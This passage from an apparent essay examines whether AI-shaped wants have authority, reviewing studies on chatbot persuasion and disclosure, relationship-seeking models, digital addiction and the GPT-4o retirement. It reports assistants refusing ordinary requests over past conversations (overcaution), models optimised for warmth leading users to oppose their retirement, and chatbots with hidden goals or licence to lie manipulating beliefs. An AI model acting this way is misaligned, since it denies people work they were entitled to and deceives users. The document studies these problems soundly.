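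Because most people had already taken the dollar, the five-point change is a net loss of about one in seven of the people who first kept their book. Of the 1,207 people in the persuasion groups, about 461 initially kept their book. After the debriefing, 73 of them switched to the dollar and 11 people switched the other way. Some of this switching might have happened anyway, since 10 of the 133 people in the search group who kept their book also switched to the dollar.

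The loss was probably greater among people the chatbot had steered. The totals cover everyone in each group, and nearly half of the people in the persuasion groups had picked a book the chatbot wasn't promoting, so they had less reason to reconsider. If the whole net loss came from people with sponsored books, and those people were as likely as anyone to be keepers, about one in four of them gave the book up.

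Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, since people it had persuaded were as likely to keep their books as people who had used the search page. On the endorsement view, the choice people make after learning about the influence matters most. Of the 461 people who first kept a book the chatbot had promoted, 388 still chose it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it, which suggests that the want was by then their own. The other 73 withdrew their requests, and an assistant should respect that too.

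Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence would look instead at how many people noticed the influence. More than three-quarters of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported no bias, so the influence was hidden from them when they chose, even if they learned of it later. On this view, the first choice was manipulated even if the person kept the book, and only the second choice, made knowing about the influence, was not. The views also disagree about the chatbot that hid its purpose. About as many people gave up their book after using it as after using the others, so the endorsement view gives no reason to judge it more harshly, but it is the worst case for anyone who objects to hidden influence.

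People can also keep a book without accepting how they came to want it. Crisp's cinema customer, who wanted the ice cream but resented the advertisement, would count here as someone who kept the purchase and was satisfied with it.

The one-dollar stake limits what the experiment can show. In a pilot with $2 on offer, almost everyone took the money, although the books cost $7.40 on average. So even the keepers mostly didn't want their books very much. People were also giving up a gift, whereas Dana would be spending her own money on something she may pay for again next year. People may be more willing to admit a mistake that cost them money, or less willing because admitting it hurts more.

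People also could not exchange their book for another. The chatbot probably did the most harm by hiding a book someone would have enjoyed more, but a reader who realised this could only keep the second-best book or take a dollar, and keeping the book might have been sensible. And learning which books were sponsored didn't tell readers what was good about the ones the chatbot had described flatly.

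### What people need to be told

People who had seen the warning and labels gave up their books after the debriefing at about the same rate as people who had seen neither. They must have learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction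 to conceal its goal.

The plain label probably failed because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, telling them does little to protect them from persuasion. The experiment can't show which part of the longer disclosure worked, because people learned about the purpose, the method and the concealment together.

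It does offer some evidence on a different worry, that people who learn a machine has manipulated them might drop a want out of annoyance. That would reveal little about whether the want was theirs. But the people who saw the instructions were not significantly angrier than those who saw only the label. They reported arguing back more in their minds, which is closer to the reflection that theories of autonomy require.

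Disclosure can also come during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw on-screen labels that named each manipulative tactic as it appeared, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained what the chatbot could achieve with it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the other participants' did. In earlier interviews, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the labels made the pushing more apparent.

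Both experiments show that disclosure can stop a shaped belief from forming. Dana's assistant has a harder problem, because by morning she already wants the app. The closest evidence on beliefs that have already formed is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model that was allowed to lie argue for it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points from an average of about 55 out of 100. The researchers then told people that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One person in a later experiment went from 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to 99%, and then down to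 10%.

On average, people who had been talked into a conspiracy theory gave it up, while most people who had been talked into a book and kept it at first still kept it later. This may be because a belief can be false and a taste for thrillers can't. It may also be because the two debriefings differed. The conspiracy debriefing supplied facts as well as explaining how people had come to hold the belief, so we can't tell whether they changed their minds because they learned they had been deceived or because they now had better evidence.

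The correction may not have undone all of the original persuasion, either. After the false case and its correction, belief ended up below its starting level, but it fell about twice as far, by 12.1 points, when the model argued against the theory from the start. This is only a hint, because the conversations differed in other ways too.

An assistant that tells Dana in the morning why it wrote to her at 2 a.m. should therefore also tell her whatever it left out that night, such as the full price or a cheaper app.

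### Approval and regret

Companies rarely debrief people, but they do collect ratings. *Who's in Charge?* gives good reasons not to infer from a favorable rating that someone accepts how the conversation influenced them. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could leave her beliefs accurate but pressure her into ranking the local economy above a forest she cares about. Or she could keep her beliefs and values but let the AI write a public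 comment that doesn't reflect her views.

This separates problems that the phrase "not really her own want" combines. If her beliefs are wrong, better information may be enough to fix the request. If the AI has displaced her values, she could have every fact right and still ask for something she will later disown. The badly written comment involves no shaped want, and she could catch the problem by reading the draft. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment on its own. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still live by her values as well as before.

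Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. Each of the three kinds appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with the most common, distortion of beliefs, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

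In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. That makes sense, because someone who believes what the AI told her has no reason to mark it down. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that people whom the model had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 from people whom it had argued away from one. As with Alice and her fast food, the influence had already changed the person giving the rating.

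A more charitable reading of the ratings is that some people may like to hand decisions over, which a person can do knowingly and for good reasons. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give one. But a thumbs-up could come from someone who gladly delegated a choice or from someone who hasn't noticed what happened, so an assistant can't use it to decide whether a user's next request is their own.

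Regret looks like better evidence, since it comes after people have seen what they did. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs of people acting against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who expressed regret in the same conversation.

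Many of these messages had led to a row or a rejection, though, and it is hard to know whether the senders would have disowned a message that worked. People also regret plenty of things they wrote without help. Counting regrets also leaves out the people an AI has influenced most. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs, in some cases by ending relationships, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Under a test that relies on complaints, the most thorough influence will tend to pass, as it would in Beth's case.

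### How far information and argument can be trusted

Dana's information and argument cases have passed nearly every test so far, partly because they assume the assistant was honest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an AI uses information and argument to win. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked about political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them.

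Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than the plain instruction did, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

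This suggests that people respond to reasons more than to psychological tricks, which could be reassuring, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated were most persuasive, conversations contained about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

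The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. The false claims more likely arise because a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of true ones. Even so, a listener can hardly check 22 claims during a chat.

Requiring accuracy reduces a model's influence but doesn't eliminate it. When Costello and colleagues told their model to use only truthful arguments for the conspiracy theories, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the model's effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. A model can still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention, and this one still moved them towards theories that were false in about nine cases out of ten.

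People also trust argument partly because the listener can answer back. Dana can argue on roughly equal terms with a friend who thinks she should sell her car. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and AI was more persuasive. If a system can out-argue a world champion, its success in convincing Dana is weaker evidence that its argument was good. She would be better protected if it also had to give her the best case against the purchase.

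Waiting until morning may weaken a want created by an argument less than one created by a badly timed offer. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change in their opinions a month after talking to GPT-4o. Someone who is still convinced the next morning may have a sound reason, or may just remember 20 facts that she never checked.

### An experiment that would settle more

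None of these studies separates learning where a want came from and learning facts that the influence had hidden. A better experiment would sell people something they pay for themselves, at a price they would notice, such as a year of an app. Some buyers would deal with a neutral assistant and others with a persuasive one, so that researchers could estimate how many would have bought it anyway. A week later, everyone would get the chance to return the product for a full refund or exchange it for a rival. Before deciding, the people who had dealt with the persuasive assistant would each get one of four messages, chosen at random:

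| What the buyer learns | What the returns would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | How often people change their minds when someone simply asks again |
| Neutral facts about all the products | How far the want depended on missing or slanted information |
| How the assistant influenced them | Whether people object to the history of the want itself |
| Both the facts and the history | Whether knowing the history changes what people make of the facts |

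The group that receives only neutral facts matters most, because without it researchers can't tell what a debriefing changed. They could also debrief some people within minutes and others after a month, to see whether their extra liking for what they chose wears off. They should ask separately whether the buyer still wants the product and whether she minds how she came to want it, since someone like Crisp's customer would answer yes to both.

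If many people returned the app after learning only the history, Dana's assistant would have a strong reason to explain its timing before acting on her request. If only the facts made a difference, a fair comparison of meditation apps would help her more than an explanation of the timing. If hardly anyone returned it for either reason, the endorsement view would support obeying most such requests. Christman's original test would still be unanswered, because Dana's later contentment can't show whether she would have resisted at the time. Researchers could get closer to an answer by describing the assistant's methods to people who haven't used it yet and asking whether they would allow those methods to be used on them.

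Dana's provider wouldn't need a university to run most of this. It already controls the offer, the message the next morning and the refund.

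## Whether a want formed by habit speaks for the person

Telling people what shaped a request does little when the influence is habit, because there may be nothing to reveal. Dana has seen every streak reminder and can accurately explain why she meditates at ten each night. The app works as the assistant said it would, and she would sincerely ask for it on any evening. The positions divide more sharply over habit than over most other influences because there is nothing false or hidden to object to. It remains unclear whether a want that repetition has strengthened still has much to do with what she enjoys or cares about.

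### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review evidence that the brain produces wanting and liking separately, although people usually assume that they want things because they enjoy them. Liking is the pleasure someone takes in a thing. Wanting, in their technical sense, is a pull towards it that can be triggered by a cue, such as the sight of a bottle. This pull may conflict with what the person thinks best.

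Their early evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

Robinson and Berridge argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes this system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. The change can last for years, so someone who sincerely wishes to quit and expects little pleasure from the drug can still relapse long after withdrawal has ended. People don't always notice this wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or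 another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

What someone sincerely says they want can therefore be a poor guide to what motivates them. But most people who try even heroin don't become addicted, and findings about drugs may not apply to chatbots. It would take separate evidence to show whether talking with an AI can make people want to do it more without liking it more.

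### Four weeks with a friendly model

The best evidence so far comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or talking about its own life. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session.

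At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the cold ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall, but those who used them reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended and about 6 points more intention to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. Four weeks of using the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

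Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 measured 0.28 on the same scale, more than halfway to the peak. A company that tuned its assistant only to please people could therefore end up near the setting that most increases their attachment, without intending to.

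Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. This pattern was only about four percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a cold one (one more case for every 23 people), so most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with a cold model too.

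These results rely heavily on what people said about themselves. "Wanting" meant agreeing with one sentence about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose in every group, mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the model, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending. The researchers also paid people to attend, so the study can't show who would have come back without pay.

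For one behavioural measure, participants could spend some of their own time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness, but the coldest version also drew many goodbyes, and the friendly and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall. The study gives good reason to think repetition can increase people's demand for an AI without making them better off, but it doesn't show that many of them were dependent on it.

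### Limits people set on themselves

Economists have measured habit in a way that relies less on ratings. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define a habit as use today that increases demand tomorrow, and a self-control problem as using more than the person would have chosen in advance. Either can exist without the other, and they count the combination as addiction.

In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app on their phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced this time over three weeks. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less also made people want them less, so in the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less than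 the other participants, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on each app. When someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and any change to the limit usually took effect only the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, so they were willing to pay to have their own later requests blocked.

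Allcott and colleagues then used a model of people's choices to estimate that, without self-control problems, use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, mainly because each day's excess use also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

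People differ widely from this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Two people could therefore ask an assistant to open the same app at the same hour when only one of them is going against their own plan.

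### The demand for GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for well over a year. Users protested, many of them in great distress. Within days, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said paying customers could have the old model back. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

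OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the demand, since people on the free plan no longer had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business and education customers kept the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

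Some people wanted the model back for reasons other than attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected posts up to March 2026 and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of them, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

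These people asked a company to keep a service running, which is a bigger request than asking an assistant to buy something. Even a request with full authority is only a reason to act, and the cost of running an old model might outweigh it. The six positions differ on how strong a reason the requests gave OpenAI.

If a sincere present request is enough, attachment does not reduce the authority of these requests. The same is true on the endorsement view for users who were glad to be attached. The answer is less certain on the historical view, because some users might have resisted their growing attachment if they had noticed the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. But by February 2026 the criticism was well known, and someone who had read it, thought about it and still wanted the model would pass Christman's revised test.

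None of these reports suggests that anyone designed GPT-4o to make its users defend it, so there is little basis for calling its influence manipulation on accounts that require an intention. Klenk's account could still apply, because it requires only indifference to people's reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, a system with no goal of surviving could still lead people to make the requests that keep it running, which is the weakness of request-anchored design on a very large scale.

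OpenAI had also helped to create the want, and it restored the model only to paying users, so what it gained is a reason for suspicion. But the company had an interest in refusing too, because retiring old models let it concentrate on new ones. A provider that could dismiss requests as unhealthy attachment could use that as an excuse to refuse any it found inconvenient.

The strict no-AI baseline gives the least plausible answer about requests to bring back GPT-4o. People who had never used the model would not have asked for its return, so under this baseline no such request has authority, even one from a professional who had spent months fitting the model into a creative business.

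OpenAI treated the requests largely as evidence of what users needed. It concluded that they needed time and liked warmth, tried to provide both, and then withdrew the model. This was a reasonable response to users who needed to move their work, but a worse one to users who wanted that particular model, because a substitute can meet the need behind a request without granting the request.

I think restoring the model in August was right on almost any of these views. OpenAI could reverse the decision later, and it gave people time to find out how much they minded. The February decision is harder to judge because six more months of use may have strengthened some people's attachment while others moved on.

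### Practising the violin

Many habits that people are glad to have would look suspicious in these experiments. A woman whose parents made her take up the violin as a child might now practise every evening, get restless if she misses a day, and enjoy an ordinary session less than she enjoyed playing her first whole tune. She wants to play more than she once did but likes it less, and she would find it hard to stop. If she asked an assistant to order new strings, the assistant would have no good reason to doubt that the request was really hers.

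Allcott and colleagues similarly say that habit alone needn't leave people worse off, since it can reflect learning or investment. Their survey also suggests that habits can be told apart by whether people wish they did more or less of them. Participants tended to say that they exercised too little and browsed social media too much, though both activities can become habits.

### Three tests for a habitual want

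The evidence suggests three ways to test a habitual want: whether it fits the person's earlier plan, whether liking has kept pace with wanting, and whether the person could easily stop. They can give different answers:

| Person | Fits an earlier plan | Liking keeps pace with wanting | Easy to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist who practises every evening | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who scrolls past a limit they set | No | Perhaps | No |
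| Someone who tried an AI companion out of curiosity and now loves it | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Dana, if she signed up hoping to meditate regularly | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, if the reminders have an obvious off switch |

Of the three, the earlier plan best separates the violinist from the person who scrolls too long. It also leads to different conclusions about the same app for different people, as it should. Its weakness is that people discover things they never planned to care about, as the curious user in the table did. Alice's two requests about food raise the same difficulty, since an instruction isn't necessarily wiser because it came first. A plan is therefore better evidence if the person has recently had a chance to revise it while they weren't tempted.

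Habits can also change plans. After four weeks with a friendly model, people in the study by Kirk and colleagues intended to seek more AI companionship, so the habit would have fit their new plans. But many participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues had used social media for years and still planned to use it less.

A gap between wanting something and liking it is a useful warning sign but a poor test. Novelty wears off in good marriages too, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, and people visit sick relatives without enjoying it. The researchers were more worried that people also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and that their health didn't improve. This suggests asking whether a person still gets what they hoped for, and the answer again depends on their plan.

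Companies often use cruder measures, such as whether people come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people driven only by wanting would also return. Altman proposed a better standard that month, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI*. He thought heavy reliance was fine if people were making progress towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with life over the years.

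A want can be someone's own even if they would find it hard to stop acting on it, as is true of the violinist and of Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy with his craving. Ease of stopping is more useful as a protection than as a test of whether a want is the person's own, because it lets them act on a change of mind. A user who has years of conversations with one model and can't take them elsewhere lacks that protection, however much they like the model.

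The limits in *Digital Addiction* show how an assistant could give earlier plans some force without ignoring new requests. If Dana tells it never to buy anything after midnight, it could let her cancel the rule at any time, with the change taking effect the next day. Her latest instruction would still override the rule, but only after a delay she had chosen. By contrast, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) describes prompts to take a break in long sessions, where OpenAI decides when they appear.

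The assistant should probably buy the subscription if Dana wanted a regular practice from the start and would still choose one in the middle of the afternoon. But a streak can replace the purpose it was meant to serve. To check for this, the assistant can offer her the same one-year subscription with the streak counter switched off. If she loses interest, the reminders had taught her to want the streak.

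### What would settle the question

Researchers could compare the three tests by following people who are about to start using an AI companion, using a meditation app with streaks, or learning the violin. Before starting, everyone would write down how much they wanted to do it and why. Over the next few months, researchers would record how much people enjoyed it and how much someone would have to pay them to go without it for a week, which measures wanting better than asking about sadness does. Half the participants, chosen at random, could set limits on themselves.

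Everyone would then stop long enough for the habit to fade. The effect of Allcott and colleagues' payments was still visible six weeks after they ended, so the break should probably last at least two months. Afterwards, people would decide whether to start again at their own expense, and the researchers could see which test had best predicted their decisions. A test would be too strict to use on anyone's requests if it raised doubts about most of the violinists who gladly started playing again.

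This experiment would assume that a person's rested judgment has authority over their habitual requests. Someone who thinks a sincere present request is enough would reject that assumption, and no result could prove it. But the results would show how often the two conflict. If nearly everyone went back to what they had been asking for, an assistant could obey most habitual requests without settling whether the assumption is right. If many people were relieved to have stopped, it would be much harder to claim that their nightly requests had spoken for them.

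## Whether a system that sees little beyond the request can apply a line

Researchers can follow people for months to learn which of their desires last, but an assistant has to answer Dana within seconds. It has her request, the preceding conversation, perhaps some memories of earlier ones, and whatever its provider has disclosed about commissions. It rarely knows about the advertisement she saw last week or her talk with her sister on Sunday. A test of whether a request has authority could therefore be correct, yet useless to a system with so little information.

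### What each position needs to know

| Position | What the assistant would have to know | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere present request is enough | That Dana means it, understands it and hasn't withdrawn it | Nearly all of this, by asking her |
| She must accept the want and how it formed | Her considered opinion, and what she would have resisted | What she reports, and its own part in the history |
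| Nobody may have manipulated her | What each shaper did and, on some accounts, intended | What it said to her itself |
| It matters who shaped the want and what they gained | Who the shapers were and who profits | Its provider's interest, if the provider discloses it |
| She must have wanted the same without the AI | What she would otherwise have asked for | An average across many customers, from an experiment |
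| The request is only evidence | How often people ask for things that don't suit them | A rough estimate, from refunds and complaints |

The view that a sincere present request is enough requires the least information, which is much of its appeal. Most other views require facts about Dana's past or her private opinions. She can report her opinions, but if the assistant has influenced them, her report may reflect that influence too.

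What the assistant said matters on nearly all of these positions, and it is easy to check. The record can show that Dana wrote at 1:52 that she was lonely, that the offer followed at 2:00, and that the message gave only the discounted price. It can't show that she would otherwise have gone to bed without buying anything. It also may not show why the offer came when it did, if the model learned the timing in training.

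The record also has to exist. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh can't see the streak reminders it sent in March. Remembering everything would fix that, but the assistant would then have a record of Dana's bad nights. Jenkins and colleagues warned that logs could become a form of surveillance. They suggest restricting who can open them and deleting routine conversation sooner than evidence a regulator may need. A provider could, for example, keep a note that a message about a user's mood triggered an offer at 2 a.m., and delete the message itself.

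### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider tries to build a detector for wrongly shaped requests anyway. Of 10,000 requests, 1% are wrongly shaped. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly shaped | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
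| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies nearly 95% of requests correctly, but only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. Acceptable requests are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If the assistant refused every flagged request, it would turn away 495 acceptable requests to stop 80 bad ones, and it would still obey 20 that it should have questioned. For half the flags to be correct, the share of acceptable requests wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

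The share of wrongly shaped requests could be well below 1%. In *Who's in Charge?*, the most common kind of severe potential harm, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. If wrongly shaped requests were that rare, only about one flag in 80 would be correct. The share also depends on which position is right. Every request that Dana wouldn't have made without her assistant counts as wrongly shaped under the strict no-AI baseline, but almost no requests do if a sincere present request is enough. Engineers would have to settle that dispute, or ignore it, before they could label a detector's training examples.

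Existing evidence suggests that a detector that caught 80% would be good. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, on-screen labels that named a chatbot's tactics reduced its effect on people's beliefs by 78%, but the labels came from the chatbot's own written plans, not from a detector. Before each reply, the researchers had the manipulative chatbot write a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden aim.

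The researchers had first tried to find the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model then labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, but only between 0.01 and 0.11 for the model and the researchers, so they abandoned it.

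A better classifier could presumably beat that one, which Smith and colleagues tried only in a pilot. The modest agreement between the humans is a more lasting problem. They had a list of 17 named tactics and the whole reply, and they still often disagreed about how to label it. The 78% therefore shows what disclosure can do when the tactics are already known. A provider could have its model record a plan in the same way, but a provider that wanted to hide its methods wouldn't.

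A more promising approach is to check only the requests most likely to have been wrongly shaped. Suppose the assistant examined only purchase requests that followed its own late-night offers to people who had just written about feeling low, and that 30% of those were wrongly shaped. Among 1,000 such requests, the same detector would correctly flag 240 and wrongly flag 35, so 87% of its flags would be right. Knowing where a request came from raises accuracy here more than any plausible improvement in reading the user's words.

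### Matching the response to the stakes

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a small response. Let p be the chance that a flagged request is wrongly shaped, H the harm of carrying out such a request, e the share of that harm that a response prevents, and C the cost of the response to someone whose request was fine. The response is worth making if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

When p is 14%, the response has to prevent more than about six times as much harm in each correctly flagged case as it causes in each false alarm.

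Suppose a year of the app costs $70, and a shaped purchase wastes all of it. Refusing prevents the whole loss, but it causes a person who really wants the app perhaps $20 worth of trouble and lost enjoyment. Six times $20 is more than $70, so the assistant shouldn't refuse. A question such as "This is $70 for the year, do you still want it?" might prevent only a fifth of the loss, which is in the range the ebook experiment suggests. That would save $14, and a needless question takes someone only a few seconds. If the provider offers an easy refund, H falls to the bother of claiming it, and the assistant may as well buy the app.

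The formula leaves out some of what people care about. Someone who thinks a sincere request is binding will say that refusing it wrongs the person, even if it barely inconveniences them, and would set C much higher. A higher C strengthens the case for the milder responses.

| Response | Cost to someone whose request was fine | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | None | The purchase is cheap or easy to undo and the record shows nothing troubling |
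| Disclose the influence | A sentence or two to read | The assistant or its provider promoted the thing requested |
| Ask a question | A few seconds | A missing fact, such as the full price, could change the answer |
| Delay | The wait | The offer came at a weak moment and nothing depends on acting at once |
| Offer an independent source | Time, and sometimes money | The sum is large, or the person has relied on the assistant for months |
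| Refuse | The whole benefit, or the trouble of getting it elsewhere | The harm would be serious and permanent, and the evidence is strong |

An assistant can combine these, for example by waiting until noon, disclosing the commission and asking again. It needs to be careful about delaying, because a wait that does no harm with a meditation app could make someone miss out on a seat on a flight. Dana could also have a good reason to want the app immediately, such as a bad night that a breathing exercise might help. The assistant could start a free trial, if there is one, and leave the payment until the next day.

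Even a short warning can do harm if it appears too often. Smith and colleagues began with a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic the chatbot had used. People in the early interviews found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it, but they read small tags under individual messages. The final version interrupted people once, after the chatbot's third reply, and let them open the rest if they wished. If 86% of an assistant's warnings are false alarms, its users will probably learn to dismiss them, including the ones that matter.

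A warning also doesn't tell people what to do next. Someone who learns that a news story is false can look up the true one, but Smith and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating them. For a purchase, the assistant can at least add things to the warning such as the full price, a rival product or a button that cancels the order.

A provider might prefer a simpler rule, such as never selling to people who say they are lonely. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* against both blanket restrictions and fixed lists of vulnerable groups. Blanket restrictions take support away from people it helps and may drive them to systems with fewer safeguards. Lists are never complete, and they turn a passing condition into a label, even though someone who is coping well in January may not be in March, after a divorce.

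Xu and colleagues propose that designers look at the situation instead: the person's state, the topic of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and product features such as memory and incentives to keep people talking. At 2 a.m., Dana's low mood and the provider's commission together make the offer troubling, though neither would be alarming alone. The assessment should end when the situation does, so the assistant wouldn't treat her as a lonely customer the following week. They make an exception for children, because what puts a child at risk often doesn't show in the conversation and age may be the only clue.

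Xu and colleagues propose a framework but offer no experiment to show that a model can recognise such situations reliably. A model applying it would face the same base rates as any other detector. Still, the framework relies on things that appear in the conversation, unlike a test based on Dana's considered opinion of her own wants. Xu and colleagues also describe protections that create new weaknesses. An assistant that asked Dana every night whether she was sure might teach her to distrust her own decisions and rely on it more.

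### Holding people to what they used to want

Memory would help an assistant notice gradual influence, but it could also lead the assistant to treat what a user used to want as what they really want. *When History Overrides Intent* collects 118 public reports of AI systems whose handling of a request depended on past conversations or an established relationship with the user. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt after several earlier "final" attempts. The assistant listed everything the user had tried that day, called it procrastination and declined to help. Another assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly.

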